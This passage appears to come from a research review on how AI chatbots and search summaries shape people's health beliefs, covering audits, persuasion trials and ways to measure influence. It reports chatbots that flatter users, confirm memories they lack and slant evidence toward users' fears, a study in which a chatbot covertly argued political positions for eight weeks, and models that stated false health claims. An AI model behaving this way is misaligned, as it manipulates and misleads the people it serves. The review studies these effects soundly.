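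Missing content rather than stated errors accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so these scores don't mean that almost half of the statements were false. Doctors had also written the criteria for somewhat longer answers. The overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency questions. A more serious problem appeared in the 2,065 questions for which doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, where 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

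Agnoli and colleagues also compared the sources. The overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results, and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and less on government and academic health sites. The cited pages scored lower on four of six quality measures, though the differences were small. But the researchers did not grade what a person would learn from reading the top five links, so the study can't show that the overviews leave people worse informed.

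Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) reached a more favorable view in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, after submitting 55,393 popular searches on all subjects in March and April. They found that the cited websites were more credible than the others on the first page, and that only 11% of claims lacked support in the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues' estimate was about 43% of cited statements. But their health questions were much harder than these popular searches, and the two teams used different software to check the claims, so neither figure is a general error rate.

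The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes a Google AI summary that wrongly told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts called "really dangerous". Slashdot's summary of the same investigation, *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), adds that Google wrongly listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, and that a cancer charity got different answers when it repeated a search.

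Google replied that the vast majority of its overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from a single web page that it also shows above the results. The later audit partly supports the first claim. Agnoli and colleagues checked overviews against a general criterion of factual correctness, and 93.4% passed, but 28% of those that passed still made a specific claim that doctors had warned against. The comparison with snippets is not very reassuring either. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care and found that overviews and snippets were inconsistent with each other in 33% of the cases where both appeared on the same results page.

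A journalist's examples can't show how often readers come to harm. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that nobody outside the companies can find out how often this happens, because harmful AI guidance leaves no record outside them and users have no way to report it. Courts may force some disclosure. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a June ruling that did not specifically concern health. Google is contesting it, according to *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (MediaPost, 2026).

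### Do warnings help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The audit of pregnancy and baby care searches found medical safeguards, such as advice to consult a professional, in only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets. Google says its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that no disclaimer appeared when users first saw the medical advice. In the same article, Pat Pataranutaporn, one of Shekar's coauthors, argues that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust and make people think more critically.

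Warnings can help only if people read them, which nobody did in the Heidelberg study. Even a warning that everyone reads has a limited effect if it is the same on every answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 answers are right and that readers believe nine in ten of both the right and the wrong answers. They believe 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a standard warning lowers both rates to seven in ten, they believe 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The warning has prevented 4 false beliefs, but also 16 true ones.

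If the warning appeared on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 5 of the 80 right ones, and halved belief wherever it appeared, readers would accept about 70 right answers and 11 wrong ones. This warning would bring trust closer to accuracy, while the standard one only lowers trust. Lower trust can still be worthwhile if the wrong answers are dangerous enough, or if people who doubt an answer go on to ask a doctor.

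### Citations and expressed doubt

Citations are currently a poor guide to whether an AI answer is right. Li and Aral found that adding references made people trust an AI answer more, and that broken or invented references raised trust as much as real ones. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, the share of cited statements that the sources supported was unrelated to an overview's accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% against 39.2%).

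Measurement error could explain some of that missing relationship, since the software and the human coders disagreed on 19 of 100 statements. Still, a row of links is probably not a sign of accuracy. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. The parent could have discovered this by opening the pages, but in Pew's data people opened cited pages in about one visit in a hundred.

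Showing the AI's level of confidence, by contrast, made people less willing to trust its answer. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence passages in orange and, for some participants, also highlighted high-confidence passages in green. They conclude that the highlighting lowers trust whether the stated confidence is high or low, but no group saw only green, so their experiment doesn't show how people react to an answer marked as high-confidence throughout.

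The researchers also measured trust in the whole answer, not in each passage, so they could not tell whether readers doubted only the orange sentences, as intended, or doubted everything equally, as they might after a standard warning. People did respond to another cue, even though it carried no information. When the researchers displayed a randomly chosen percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful, high percentages raised trust and low ones reduced it.

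Users might find warnings about uncertainty easier to use if they were more specific. A chatbot could label its answer about the usual dose of a drug as confident, but its answer about whether the drug is safe with the user's other medication as uncertain. The user would then know what to ask a pharmacist. But this only helps if the answers labeled uncertain are wrong more often than those labeled confident.

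## Does an answer fitted to the user change beliefs more?

Fitting an argument to a person's background makes it only slightly more persuasive, at least in politics. Agreeing with the person has a larger effect. People who discuss a quarrel with a chatbot that takes their side end up surer that they were right than people whose chatbot does not. Health differs from both cases because a fact about the user, such as a normal test result, can be the best evidence for the right answer.

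### Four things called personalization

Suppose a man who fears he has ALS tells a chatbot that his calf keeps twitching. The chatbot could use a relevant medical fact, such as the normal result of a neurologist's exam last month. It could recall from a past conversation that he asked the same thing on Monday. It could adapt its arguments to his profile, for instance by explaining the risk in numbers because he is an engineer. Or it could agree that he is right to suspect ALS simply because he sounds convinced.

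Only the medical fact changes the right answer. A doctor who learned that the exam was normal would think ALS less likely, but would not think it more likely just because the patient was convinced they had it. Adapting to a profile should change the explanation, not the answer. Memory can serve any of these purposes, so its effect depends on what the system stores and how it uses that information.

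A chatbot that has the man's exam result may still play it down to match his fear, which can cancel the benefit of having the result. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, divides such sycophancy into three types: accepting a false statement, going along with an exaggerated opinion, and confirming a memory that the chatbot doesn't have. If the man wrote "as I told you, my grip is getting weaker" when he hadn't told it that, a chatbot that confirmed the memory would be adding a false symptom to his case.

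### Google barely personalized health searches

Eli Pariser warned in his book on the "filter bubble" that search engines would show people only what an algorithm predicted they wanted. In one of his examples, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies.

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues checked how common such differences were. In fall 2012, they had 200 Google users in the United States run 80 searches each. Two nearly unused accounts ran each search at the same moment as the user. Their results sometimes differed by chance, and the researchers subtracted that difference. On average, personalization changed 11.7% of the results, and the top results changed less than the lower ones. Searches about companies and politics varied most. "What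 is gout", "what is lupus" and "psoriatic arthritis" were among the ten searches that varied least.

The researchers then created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Only being logged in and the user's location measurably changed the search results. The age and gender on the account did not, and neither did a week of searching, clicking or browsing in the style of a particular group. One search could affect the results of the next only if the two were within ten minutes of each other.

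Google therefore probably showed a 15-year-old and a 65-year-old much the same pages about a symptom. That kept them from seeing very different information, but it also meant neither got the base rates for their own age, which White and Horvitz had wanted search engines to provide.

The 11.7% is a minimum, because the researchers' setup turned off some kinds of personalization, and a week may be too short for Google to learn much about an account. But later evidence from real users also suggests that personalization is limited. Northeastern University describes a study that recorded the Google results of 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020. People's politics had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, and a more consistent relationship with the results they chose to follow.

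DuckDuckGo, a Google rival that advertises unpersonalized search, has disputed this account. According to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’*, Google replied that results usually differ for other reasons, such as location, language and timing.

If search kept people in a bubble, then, it was mostly because of what they typed and clicked. This makes search a poor guide to personalized chatbots. A search engine has almost no information about its users' health, while a chatbot can draw on a long conversation, a stored profile and a medical file.

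### What a profile adds to an argument

The best evidence on tailored arguments comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models that were told to argue for a given position. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

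The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the arguments. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's first rating and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that came with details such as the person's age, gender and party. In the third, a separate model used the same kinds of details to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point. A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of that.

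| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the arguments | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of reading a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

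Developers have since replaced the leading models in these experiments, so the effect sizes may have changed. The 0.43 points don't cover everything a chatbot does to fit its answer to a person. Even without a profile, the models could reply to each objection. This may explain part of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message, although a conversation also has room for more facts.

Facts seem to account for most of the persuasion. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

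Newer models have shown the same pattern against expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI's replies were also longer, at about 294 words compared with the debaters' 54.

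When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Losing information seems to have mattered more than losing any personal connection.

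People who received more claims were not necessarily better informed. False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. A health chatbot that overwhelmed its users with confident details could have the same effect.

Most of the change did not last. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate test, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

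### Why health may be different

We can only infer how these results apply to health. The models were instructed to persuade people to adopt a political position or donate, while someone with a symptom usually asks an open question and wants the truth. People may also pay more attention to an answer about their own body than to one about housing policy.

Personal details also affect the substance of a health answer more than that of a political argument. A patient's age can change the likelihood of a heart attack 25-fold, whereas a voter's age has little bearing on whether a housing policy would work, so it can only help a model choose its words. Some personalization in health therefore adds information, which is what made political arguments persuasive. The figure of 0.43 points may be a fair guess for the effect of explaining a risk differently to an engineer and a painter, but it probably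 understates the effect of telling someone what their own test result means.

### What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. The researchers used posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

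In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half got a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others got one that did not. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

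In two further experiments, people read prepared answers about invented conflicts. A warm, humanlike style did not change the effect of agreement on their judgments, and neither did telling people the answer came from a person. A chatbot that sounds colder but still takes the user's side would probably do as much harm as a warmer one. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

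A chatbot can mislead by agreeing even if everything it writes is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the evidence people see. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory, and a user who takes them for a fair sample becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average, a small effect, and its help made the rule harder to discover. Random examples that fitted the real rule worked better, because some contradicted what people expected.

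The man with the twitching calf could have the same problem. "Twitching can be a symptom of ALS" is true, and so are many other sentences about the disease. If the chatbot's answer includes only those, he can't tell how many equally true sentences about harmless twitching it left out.

A chatbot that supports whatever the user believes can mislead even a perfect reasoner, according to the mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The simulated user states a belief, the chatbot chooses a reply that supports it, and the user becomes surer and says so. These spirals were much rarer when simulated users knew that chatbots may be sycophantic, but sycophancy still contributed to them. Real people may be more or less careful than the simulated users, so the model can't show how often this happens in practice.

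### Evidence that people allow for flattery

A large experiment found that sycophantic chatbots can still bring people closer together. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either after talking to a chatbot or without one. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, both of which OpenAI has since replaced.

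The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's first leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used it than if they decided alone. It also made users somewhat more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

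Conlon and Schwardmann also told some chatbots to be more sycophantic. This weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. The researchers suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, and that agreement misleads them only when it exceeds what they are used to. People who used AI less than once a week moved less toward the other side, which fits this explanation.

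Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a more critical one, so their experiment can't show whether the agreeable one made people surer than they would have been without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chatbot, and their result suggests that a somewhat biased adviser may be better than none if it also provides new facts. But the decisions in their experiment were mostly small, and people may give up a first thought about an investment more easily than the belief that a friend treated them badly.

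Cheng and colleagues also found that people preferred the agreeable chatbot, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot in their study as less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people like some agreement but become suspicious when there is too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured sycophancy in the opening replies of 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary chatbot, and the researchers found no rise over time.

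People may find it harder to discount a chatbot's agreement that they could be ill than to discount flattery. They know an adviser might praise them just to please them, but a chatbot that agrees they could have ALS doesn't seem to be trying to please them. Agreement can also falsely reassure someone who would rather not see a doctor about chest pain.

The user's view may also be implicit in the question. "Since twitching is the first sign of ALS, how long do I have?" contains a false assumption, because most twitching is unrelated to the disease. A chatbot that gives a life expectancy without correcting the assumption has accepted it, even if it never writes "you're right". Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, warns that language models often fail to redirect such questions, and cites a January 2026 study of how models handle misconceptions in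 real health conversations. Paruchuri and colleagues' collection of health conversations suggests that ordinary users ask leading questions.

### Does memory make a chatbot more agreeable?

A chatbot that knows more about its user has more to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on quarrels like those in Cheng and colleagues' study, with and without the students' conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them. Another AI judged whether each answer told the user they had done anything wrong.

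| Model | Change in agreement with a memory profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change |

For three of the models, agreement rose more with the short profile than with the full conversations, possibly because a summary keeps the traits that stand out and drops most of the surrounding detail. By contrast, the full conversations made Llama 4 Scout 25% more agreeable. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either, so memory doesn't necessarily make a model agree more. The results can't show how current chatbots respond when their memory includes a user's fear of illness, because the companies have replaced most of these models and the students were asking about quarrels.

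Some of the increase did not come from information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after artificial conversations that contained nothing about the student. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) can separate these causes by giving models profiles that either match the invented user or don't, and conversation histories that either reveal a personality or are purely analytical. If a mismatched profile makes a model just as agreeable as a matching one, its agreeableness doesn't depend on who the user is.

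Jain and colleagues also found that models slanted their explanations of political topics toward the user's views only when the models could work out what those views were. A person who fears ALS usually names it, so a health chatbot rarely has to guess what the user fears.

### Three questions about twitching

Suppose the man with the twitching calf asks about it on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, describing it the same way each time. One chatbot has stored that he had a normal neurological exam last month, after the twitching began. Another has stored only that he is worried about ALS.

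Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 people who see a doctor about twitching have ALS, and that the exam is normal for 5% of people with ALS at this stage and 95% of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 5/95, which gives odds of about 1 to 19,000 after a normal exam. The first chatbot can use these odds on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday, because nothing has happened in between that would change them.

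The second chatbot has no new evidence, so its estimate should stay at 1 in 1,000. Storing the man's fear in his profile makes two mistakes more likely. The chatbot may count each message about the same twitch as a new symptom. If twitching makes ALS three times as likely, counting it two extra times raises the estimate to about 1 in 110. The chatbot may also put ALS at the top of every answer because his profile mentions it. He would then see the disease three times in a week and could mistake this for three separate opinions, when all three came from his own worry.

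By Saturday, the two chatbots' estimates could differ by a factor of about 170. Yet both answers would feel personal, since one mentions his exam and the other his long-standing concern, so a survey asking whether an answer felt personalized would not distinguish between them.

The stored exam would be much weaker evidence if it were two years old, or if the man had since noticed that he was tripping over his foot. The first chatbot should therefore check the exam's date and ask about new weakness before relying on the result. Memory could also help it recognize that he has asked three times, as ChatGPT did with the man who kept measuring his blood pressure.

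### What linking medical records might do

Several companies now sell or give away the kind of memory that the first chatbot needs. Athni compared their products in April 2026.

| Product | What users can add | How users got access in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (OpenAI) | Medical records, data from wellness apps, documents such as imaging reports | Free |
| Claude for Healthcare (Anthropic) | Health records, lab results, data from wearable devices | With a paid subscription |
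| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | Medical records, data from wearable devices | Waitlist |

All three can explain lab results and look for trends. Copilot Health also shows answers written by experts at institutions such as Harvard Health and helps users find a doctor who takes their insurance. Athni expects such products to widen access to care and possibly reduce hospital visits, but also raises concerns about misdiagnosis, overreliance and "hypochondria spirals".

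Athni gives no results on whether linking records makes the answers more accurate or the users more worried. The article mentions that another Microsoft system solved 80% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for experienced doctors. We can infer little about Copilot Health from this, because someone had already chosen and arranged the facts in those cases. A real medical file contains old prescriptions, duplicate entries and tests unrelated to the user's question.

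Giving a chatbot more facts can make its answer worse. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, adding normal blood results made the crisis-line banner disappear. A linked medical record could add dozens of such irrelevant results without the user noticing.

An answer fitted to the user could either reduce or increase worry. A normal scan in the user's file might settle a question that general information could not. But most long files also contain a few values just outside the normal range, and a chatbot that comments on each one gives an anxious person new things to ask about.

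Linked health records may also make people rely more on a chatbot's answer, whether or not the answer is better. An answer that cites the user's own cholesterol looks objective, and in Cheng and colleagues' study, agreement swayed people more when they thought the adviser was objective. A chatbot that agrees with the user's fear could therefore be more convincing if it has access to the user's records.

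An experiment could separate these effects by varying the information the chatbot receives. Researchers could recruit people with twitching whom a neurologist has already examined, and randomly decide whether the chatbot gets the exam result and whether it gets a note about the person's fear. If the exam result is what changes beliefs, people's estimates of their risk should move toward the neurologist's only when the chatbot has that result. If the note alone raises those estimates, the chatbot's answers are amplifying fears people already had. A further group could get answers that cite harmless but irrelevant details from their files, such as an old vaccination. If these people trust the chatbot as much as those whose answers use the exam, an answer only has to seem personal to win their trust.

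## How should a chatbot's influence on beliefs be measured?

A chatbot influences someone's belief if that person ends up believing something they would not have believed without it. Nobody can observe what the same person would have believed without the chatbot, so researchers have to compare a group that used it with a group that did not. The size of the influence then depends on what the second group did instead.

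Much of the search research lacked such a comparison. White and Horvitz's logs recorded what people typed but not what they believed. Surveys, such as the one by Kikuchi and colleagues, record what people remember and how they rate a tool. Levine and Mehrotra's before-and-after study had no comparison group of people who did not search. The University of Florida reported a correlation between anxiety and asking AI about health, but a correlation can't show whether anxiety leads people to ask AI or asking AI makes them anxious.

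### Three measures of influence

Suppose researchers ask people with a headache how likely it is, from 0% to 100%, that they have a brain tumor. The belief shift is the change in this estimate that the tool caused:

belief shift = mean final belief with the tool − mean final belief under a named alternative

The belief shift has a direction, but it doesn't show whether people's beliefs improved. For that, researchers need a reference answer, such as the risk that medical records give for similar headaches. The accuracy change is how much closer people came to it on average:

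accuracy change = mean |first belief − reference| − mean |final belief − reference|

The vertical bars mean only the size of each gap counts, so estimates that are too high don't cancel out estimates that are too low. A positive result means people moved closer to the reference.

Gross change is the share of people who changed their answer at all:

gross change = number of people who changed their answer ÷ number of people

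Comparing each person's answers before and after they use a chatbot can reveal changes that an average hides. In Levine and Mehrotra's study, some participants' triage answers improved and others got worse, so overall accuracy stayed almost the same.

If researchers assign people to groups at random, they can calculate the belief shift from final beliefs alone, because the groups start out alike on average. The other two measures also require each person's first answer. Giving a first answer may make people reluctant to change it, so researchers could ask for one from only a random half of each group and check whether the two halves' final answers differ.

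### How an average of 8% can hide an anxious tenth

Suppose everyone starts with an estimate of 10% and the reference is 1%. (These numbers are invented, and the real risk for an ordinary headache is far below 1%.) Each person then does nothing, searches the web or asks a chatbot.

| | No tool | Search | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate before | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average estimate after | 11% | 16% | 8% |
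| Accuracy change, if nobody goes below 1% | −1 point | −6 points | +2 points |
| Chatbot's belief shift against this alternative | −3 points | −8 points | |

The chatbot's effect is −3 points compared with no tool and −8 points compared with search. Its developer could truthfully advertise the 8-point reduction, but 5 of those points are there because searching alarmed people. A study that surveyed only chatbot users, before and after, would find a 2-point drop and understate the effect, because their estimates would have risen by 1 point without any tool.

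Suppose a tenth of the chatbot users are very anxious about their health and end at 26%, while the rest average 6%. The overall average is still 8%, because 0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 6 = 8, and the accuracy change is still 2 points. But the anxious tenth moved 16 points further from the reference, while the others moved 4 points closer on average.

Gross change may not reveal the problem either. If each of the others ended at exactly 6%, everyone changed their answer, so gross change is 100%. If the researchers ignore changes of less than 5 points, it falls to 10%. To find the anxious tenth, they would have to measure health anxiety before the study and report anxious people's results separately. They have good reason to do so, because in Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues' survey, highly health-anxious people were much less likely to feel the same or better after a search.

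Even an average of 26% among anxious users would not show that the chatbot harmed them. If equally anxious people averaged 40% after searching the web, the chatbot left its users 14 points less alarmed than a search would have. If equally anxious people averaged 12% with no tool, the chatbot left its users 14 points more alarmed than they would have been without it.

Measuring errors in percentage points also makes false reassurance look harmless. If someone's estimate falls from 10% to 0.1% when the reference is 1%, their error shrinks from 9 points to 0.9, which looks like an improvement. But the estimate has gone from ten times too high to ten times too low, and the person may now ignore a headache that needs attention. Researchers should therefore also measure errors as ratios, usually by taking logarithms, which would count these two errors as equally large.

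### What should the chatbot be compared with?

Comparing chatbot users with a group given no tool provides the clearest estimate of the chatbot's own effect. It also shows whether people would have been better off not looking into the question, which a comparison with search cannot show. But few people with a phone and a worrying symptom would do nothing. Participants left to wait may also forget the symptom or brood over it, so researchers can give them an unrelated task that takes the same time.

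The choice of control group may affect the result. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* combined trials of therapy chatbots and found that the chatbots reduced anxiety symptoms by 0.28 standard deviations compared with passive control groups and by 0.18 compared with active ones, although chance could explain the gap between the two figures.

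Search is the more practical comparison, because many people who stopped asking a chatbot would go back to a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for politics. The researchers randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to look into two of four political topics with either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbots used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, all now out of date. Participants rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after their research, so the two topics they didn't research showed how much answers changed without it.

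Doing research increased people's belief in true statements relative to false ones by an estimated .26 in Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model. The chatbots' estimated advantage over search was only .02. The team concludes that the two work equally well, but the evidence is too weak to show this. They had decided in advance that a difference between −.05 and .05 would be negligible, and showing equivalence requires the whole plausible range to fall within those limits. The plausible range was −.09 to .13, so the chatbots could have been better than search by half the benefit of doing any research, or worse by about a third of it.

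The same team also told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side, and found no difference between this version and the ordinary one in people's belief in true and false statements. The arguments may still have persuaded people, because if some moved toward a claim and others moved away from it, depending on which side the model argued, the changes could have cancelled out in the average. To detect persuasion, researchers have to measure how far people moved toward the side the model argued for.

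Comparing a chatbot with search has two further problems. A chatbot that does better than search may still do harm if search does more harm. And unless researchers control or record whether searchers saw AI summaries in the search results, they may be comparing two AI-written answers.

A clinician is the right comparison when a chatbot replaces a visit. But clinicians are expensive, sometimes wrong and often unavailable when symptoms start. If researchers compared chatbots only with clinicians, a chatbot that was much better than nothing could look harmful. The comparison also requires real clinicians. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes an experiment in which 1,502 US adults read fictional conversations with a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The experiment tested how people respond to an adviser's identity, but not what they would have believed after talking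 to a nurse who could question them.

Some trials compare chatbots only with one another. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 US adults in its health app. People who used either of two chatbots designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit were more likely to feel prepared than people who used a chatbot with minimal instructions. This result helps a developer choose a design, but it doesn't show whether any of the three is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

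### Why beliefs, anxiety, confidence and actions need separate measures

Suppose two people with headaches both lower their estimates of the chance that they have a brain tumor from 10% to 8%. One is relieved, but the other had never put a number on the fear and now can't stop thinking about the 8%. Their beliefs changed by the same amount, but their anxiety moved in opposite directions. Both may still see a doctor, since an 8% chance is well worth checking.

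These measures have diverged in real studies too. Levine and Mehrotra's participants became slightly better at diagnosis but no less anxious. Yun and Bickmore's respondents acted differently on information from sources they trusted about equally.

Confidence can also change when people stay on the same side of a question. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they strengthened anyone's views. In health, lower confidence can be useful if it makes someone with a wrong self-diagnosis more willing to listen to a doctor, but it is harmful if it makes someone doubt good advice.

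All of these measures except action rely on self-report, and participants may give the answers they think the researchers want. To reduce this risk, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) told participants that the study was about general attitudes to using AI for health information. It also measured their trust in language models separately from their confidence in deciding when to rely on them.

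### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to have a single conversation with a chatbot that argues with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens in more ordinary use. Registered voters in three US states first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

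In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot measure, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point effect is indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

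Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. To estimate the effect on people the covert arguments reached, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who received a covert argument. The result, 0.068, is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open conversation.

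Timing also favored the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while someone in the covert group might have last seen an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for an argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, or about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This is only a rough check, because these people differed from the rest in what they had chosen to talk about.

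A larger dose of covert arguments did not clearly have a larger effect on opinions. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to make one. The third of people with the most predicted openings received 1.87 covert arguments on average, and the third with the fewest received 0.78, but the two groups' opinions moved by similar amounts. Both doses are tiny, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a dose effect as large as the average effect of the whole eight weeks.

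Health questions differ from this experiment because people seldom bring up basic income, whereas someone who asks about a headache has chosen the subject and gets a whole answer about it. Their exposure is closer to that in the open conversation, although an ordinary health chatbot isn't trying to win an argument. So neither the 1-point nor the 21-point figure is a good forecast for health. Total influence still depends on how often people encounter a message as well as on how much it affects them each time.

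### How long does a changed belief last?

A belief that fades within a week matters less than one that lasts, unless the person acts on it first. During the four weeks before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues also had people discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favorably or gave a balanced view. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Effects may shrink much further with more time. In the persuasion experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of the effect had disappeared after five to ten months.

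Beliefs about health may not fade in the same way as other beliefs. A person may forget what a chatbot said about a headache once the pain stops, then remember it at the next headache. Researchers also need to measure anxiety more than once, because reassurance may relieve it at first but lead to more checking later.

Studies of repeated use need a comparison group too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions with some people, had a questionnaire-based profile of others, and had no personal information about the rest. The researchers conclude that how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalization.

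Random assignment supports the study's conclusion about personalization, but its conclusion about repeated use is less certain. Everyone used a chatbot every day, so to measure the effect of repeated use, the researchers could only compare people with themselves on earlier days. Some of the change might have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

### When researchers can only offer access

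Researchers can't make people use a chatbot for months, or stop others from using one. But they can randomly offer some people access and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it. This is called an encouragement design. The hospital experiment in China worked this way, and Velez and colleagues' estimate for the people they reached uses the same formula:

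effect of use = difference in average outcome ÷ difference in the share who used the tool

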